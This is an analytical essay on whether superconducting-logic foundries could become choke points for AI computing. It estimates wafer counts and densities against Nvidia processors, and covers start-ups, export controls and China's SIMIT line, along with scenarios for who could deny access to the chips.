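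Superconducting computers could be much harder to find than silicon ones. Sastry and colleagues describe an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia H100 processors that draws more than 25 megawatts before cooling. At their rated speed, those processors perform about 20 exaflops. Imec's proposed shoebox computer would match that speed while drawing about half a megawatt, including refrigeration, so a regulator looking for large electricity users could easily miss it. The foundries are also small, and outsiders know what most of their production lines can do mainly from what their engineers publish.

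Regulators could measure the computing power of superconducting hardware about as easily as that of silicon, because operations per second can be counted for any technology. But a regulator who knew only how many junctions a foundry had delivered could badly misjudge what they could do. *Stateless Stochastic Computing for Generative AI on Superconducting Logic* compares two ways to build the same image generator. The version that computes with streams of random bits is 32 to 51 times smaller than the one that uses ordinary binary arithmetic, though it takes longer to produce each image.

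Sastry and colleagues also recommend that governments leave small-scale AI computing alone and periodically review the list of controlled technologies. On that advice, today's superconducting chips would need no special AI rules, but a large rise in density would be a good reason to reconsider.

### How many wafers would replace one AI processor?

A rough way to estimate what the lines could supply is to count devices. Nvidia's Blackwell processor has 208 billion transistors. A 300-millimetre wafer has an area of 707 cm², so at imec's latest density:

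707 cm² × 3.8 million per cm² ≈ 2.7 billion junctions per wafer

208 billion ÷ 2.7 billion ≈ 77 wafers

Superconducting circuits can make up some of the difference by running faster. *A System Level Performance Evaluation for Superconducting Digital Systems* compares imec's design, at 30 GHz, with 5-nanometre silicon at 2 GHz. If each junction did 15 times as much work as a transistor, about five wafers would be enough. The table applies the same method to other lines.

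| Line and density | Junctions per wafer | Wafers to match one Blackwell | Wafers if junctions do 15 times the work |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| SIMIT, 65,000 per cm² | 5.1 million | 41,000 | 2,700 |
| Lincoln Laboratory, 15 million per cm² | 4.7 billion | 44 | 3 |
| imec, 3.8 million per cm² | 2.7 billion | 77 | 5 |
| imec's target, 400 million per cm² | 283 billion | 0.7 | 0.05 |

These are minimums, because they assume that circuits cover the whole wafer and every junction works.

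A data centre needs thousands of processors. Imec would need about 100,000 wafers at its latest density to match 20,000 Blackwells, even with the factor of 15. The foundry in the NSA's plan for a petaflops computer would have started 240 wafers a month, and would take 36 years to make that many. At imec's target density, the same foundry could match the 20,000 Blackwells in about four months.

The result depends almost entirely on density. At today's densities, no one could supply AI data centres with superconducting processors, so no one could gain much by withholding them. If imec reached its target, one modest-sized plant could supply a large data centre, and its owner's decisions would matter a great deal.

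### Why a junction is not equivalent to a transistor

Device counts give only a rough comparison because a logic gate needs different numbers of junctions and transistors. An AND gate takes about 11 junctions in classic SFQ logic but only six transistors in silicon, and the SFQ circuit also needs splitters and timing cells. In the image generator, leaving out many of the timing cells cut the junctions in a processing stage by 40 to 47 per cent. The designers could do this because random bit streams, unlike ordinary arithmetic, tolerate poor timing.

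The factor of 15 for speed is also optimistic. Every SFQ gate waits for the clock, so a calculation that depends on its own previous result must wait for a pulse to pass through the whole loop of gates. An earlier study of SFQ accelerators, cited in the image generator paper, found that slow memory held them below 40 per cent of their top speed. At 40 per cent, matching one Blackwell would take 13 wafers instead of five.

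Memory also takes up a great deal of space. imec's comparison shows how much:

| Measure | 5-nanometre silicon | imec's superconducting design |
|---|---:|---:|
| Devices per mm² | 170 million | 4 million |
| Devices per memory cell | 6 | 8 |
| Area of a memory cell (µm²) | 0.021 | 1.86 |

The superconducting memory cell is almost 90 times as large, even in a design that assumes the target density. At the density imec has shown so far, a whole wafer of memory would hold:

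2.7 billion junctions ÷ 8 per bit ≈ 336 million bits ≈ 42 megabytes

On imec's figures, about 9 mm² of 5-nanometre silicon holds the same amount.

Arithmetic needs far fewer junctions. imec's unit for multiplying and adding 16-bit numbers has about 8,000. At 30 GHz, about 16,500 of these units would match the rated speed of an H100, just under one quadrillion 16-bit operations a second. Together they would contain about 130 million junctions and take up 35 cm² at the density imec has shown. One wafer could therefore hold enough units to match about 20 H100s, but it would have no room for anything else.

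A superconducting foundry might be able to make the arithmetic circuits for an AI processor long before it could make the memory. imec's design keeps the AI model in ordinary memory chips cooled to 77 kelvin, with 2 terabytes for every 64 processors. A company with a monopoly on superconducting chips would still depend on silicon memory makers, who could hold up production of the computer just as effectively.

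### Who would order superconducting AI chips

SIMIT's neural-network chips show that superconducting circuits can classify simple patterns. As far as its designers know, the image generator would be the first generative AI model on superconducting circuits, but it exists only as a tested design. Its smallest four-step version, with the model's weights built into the wiring, needs 2.8 million junctions. A version that could load different weights would need 31 to 75 million, roughly 40 to 90 times as many as the largest SFQ circuit demonstrated. Even that version would produce only small pictures, such as handwritten digits.

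At least two start-ups want to go further. Snowcap Compute raised $23 million in June 2025 to develop superconducting AI chips, and Intel's former chief executive Pat Gelsinger joined its board (Reuters' *Snowcap Compute raises $23 million for superconducting AI chips* (2025)). Its chief science officer, Anna Herr, and chief technology officer, Quentin Herr, led imec's scientific work on superconducting logic. The company lists a former senior vice president of GPU engineering at Nvidia among its advisers.

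Snowcap planned to have a first basic chip by the end of 2026 and expected to use existing factories and standard 300-millimetre wafers, according to SiliconANGLE's *Superconducting chip startup Snowcap Compute reels in $23M* (2025). It isn't publicly clear who will make the chip. imec would be an obvious choice because the Herrs helped develop its process, but that doesn't prove Snowcap has a contract there. Snowcap has no plant of its own, so it will depend on whoever makes its chips.

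Photonics Online reports that Great Sky, which is working with imec, has had several chip designs made and has tested its technology on data from a fusion reactor. If imec withdrew, Great Sky would struggle to find another partner that can combine superconducting circuits with silicon on 300-millimetre wafers.

The armed forces may have a use for the technology before data centres do. Johnson describes radar and radio receivers with many antennas, whose signals a processor must continuously multiply and add. These receivers need more than ten petaflops at low power but often very little memory, which suits superconducting logic. A defence ministry might also accept a high price and buy only a few machines, so a small research line could be important even if it never supplied a data centre.

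How much a developer would lose without these chips depends on how much they outperform silicon. In imec's model, 64 superconducting processors trained three language models 3.5 to 4.4 times as fast as 64 H100s. A developer that couldn't get them might catch up with about four times as many H100s, but would use more electricity. In the model, each superconducting processor also receives 16 terabytes of data a second from main memory, while the design's baseline link supplies only 0.47, and a slower link would reduce the advantage.

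### Why a foundry might have leverage

The best argument that the foundries could have leverage is that superconducting manufacture depends on experience. SIMIT's engineers have been able to read Lincoln Laboratory's detailed papers since 2015, but the largest circuits they have described in detail are still tiny compared with Lincoln's. SIMIT has different goals, but the gap still suggests that a published recipe isn't enough for a new line to make large circuits quickly.

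IBM similarly needed specialised tools and processes to make its first quantum chips, which it built on a 200-millimetre research line at Yorktown Heights, New York. A company that leaves an established foundry has to rebuild such expertise elsewhere.

It may also struggle to find a willing factory, because silicon factories are wary of unfamiliar metals, which can contaminate their other products. Bhaskar writes that negotiations often take months and the first wafer several more quarters, which fits the delays the FTC's chairman feared.

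Some analysts see similar weaknesses across quantum computing. *Quantum chokepoints* (Amoah, Bazilian and Matisek, 2026) presents manufacturing as a limit on the quantum race and discusses IonQ's purchase of SkyWater as a move to secure production capacity. The MIT Center for Transportation & Logistics found that the supply network for quantum computers would collapse if about 25 of its best-connected companies dropped out. That makes the network fragile, but it might also make it hard for one company, or even one country, to control.

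### Why the leverage may not last

Superconducting foundries have no equipment comparable to the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the most advanced silicon chips. Only the Dutch company ASML makes EUV machines, which took decades and billions of dollars to develop. According to Sastry and colleagues, some analysts think chipmakers could manage without EUV, but much less efficiently. A government that controls exports of these machines can therefore hold back another country's entire chip industry.

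Even imec's target density requires only 193-nanometre lithography, which Chinese companies already use to make 28-nanometre silicon chips. A country without a superconducting line mainly lacks people who know how to run one, and it can train or hire them.

Money isn't much of an obstacle either. In 2005 the NSA's panel estimated that chip manufacturing for its programme would cost about $125 million. IBM has committed more than $10 billion over five years to quantum computing, according to Futurum Group's *Will a U.S. Quantum Foundry Leverage $4.6 Billion in New Capital*. A 300-millimetre plant would cost far more than the panel's estimate, but a chipmaker that already owned one would mainly have to pay to develop the process.

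Attempts to exclude China may also encourage it to build its own supply chain. RUSI's *Export Controls Accelerate China’s Quantum Supply Chain*, a commentary by Elias Huber, argues that this has happened in quantum technology. Chinese laboratories used to prefer established foreign suppliers, but American controls forced them to buy from local suppliers and help those suppliers improve. Huber thinks this was easier than it would be in silicon, because the quantum supply chain is shallower and less specialised. He writes mostly about refrigerators and other equipment, not foundries, but the argument applies well to SIMIT. It already had a fabrication line and kept making chips after the United States restricted sales to it in 2024.

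The Regulatory Review's *Quantum Technology and Export Controls* reports an argument by Alexandr Svetlicinii and Xueji Su of the University of Macau that quantum technology is hard to control through exports because the industry is too young to have established supply chains and choke points. Superconducting logic does have potential choke points, because there are so few fabrication lines, but the industry is so young that blocking one would stop very little.

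### Refrigerators and niobium as alternatives

Analysts often identify choke points in the quantum supply chain other than foundries. The International Institute for Strategic Studies lists dilution refrigerators, cryogenic systems, purified silicon and control electronics (The Quantum Insider's *Western Quantum Export Controls Are Evolving Into an Industrial Strategy* (2026)). Vidal Bustamante and Burke (2026), in *Quantum's Industrial Moment*, a report for the think tank CNAS, also warn that few companies make dilution refrigerators and that the refrigerators need helium-3, which is scarce and tightly regulated.

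These concerns apply mainly to qubits. Digital logic runs warmer and needs neither a dilution refrigerator nor helium-3. A large superconducting computer would still need an industrial helium refrigerator, so the companies that make those could delay it. But they also supply particle accelerators and other customers, so a government that wanted to cut off only AI users would have to check who was buying.

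Niobium is another candidate. Brazil produces about 90 per cent of the world's supply, most of it from one mine, and the United States imports all it uses (The Quantum Insider's *Scientists Propose Early-Warning System for Quantum Supply Chain* (2026)). But chips contain very little. Eight niobium films, each 200 nanometres thick, on a 200-millimetre wafer weigh:

8 × 200 nm × 314 cm² × 8.6 g/cm³ ≈ 0.4 gram

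Even if 90% of the metal missed the wafer during sputtering, one kilogram would be enough for more than 200 wafers. A foundry could easily store several years' supply, so an embargo would have little effect.

### Who could deny what in three possible futures

Superconducting chips may be made only on research lines until at least 2030, when imec's present roadmap ends. If so, the Pentagon could decide which American groups get large circuits from Lincoln Laboratory, and AIST and imec could also turn away users. A refusal might delay a research project by a year or more, but it wouldn't reduce anyone's supply of AI computing. The main exception would be military equipment such as radar processors. The United States could keep the chips for such equipment to itself, because it would need only a few and no commercial supplier would offer an alternative.

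If imec transferred its process to commercial 300-millimetre factories, the foundries could become much more important. imec could refuse a licence, the first manufacturer to get the process working could put its own customers first, and the government of the country where the chips were made could block exports of finished chips. All three would have the most power while only one manufacturer could run the process, and less as others learned it, unless imec granted an exclusive licence. Governments could still control sales of the chips, much as they now control sales of Nvidia's, but superconducting technology would give them little extra power.

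The quantum foundries planned by IBM and GlobalFoundries might be candidates for a commercial transfer, but neither company has announced a digital process. A transfer would probably need a customer with a large order for processors, and no one has placed one.

In the third case, China would use SIMIT's line and its existing silicon factories to build a separate industry. The United States and its allies could still slow the work and make it more expensive by refusing to sell China chips, spare parts and measuring instruments, but they couldn't stop production once Chinese suppliers had replaced the equipment. China could decide which of its own companies received the chips, and could sell chips to countries that can't get American licences. Huber already expects strong domestic competition to push Chinese quantum suppliers to export.

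Western governments would also lose information. A foundry receives its customers' designs, so a government that works closely with one can learn who is trying to build a large processor and how far they have got. It couldn't learn this from a Chinese production line that stopped publishing. If imec's efficiency figures are right, computers built with that line's chips would also use too little electricity to be identified by their power consumption.
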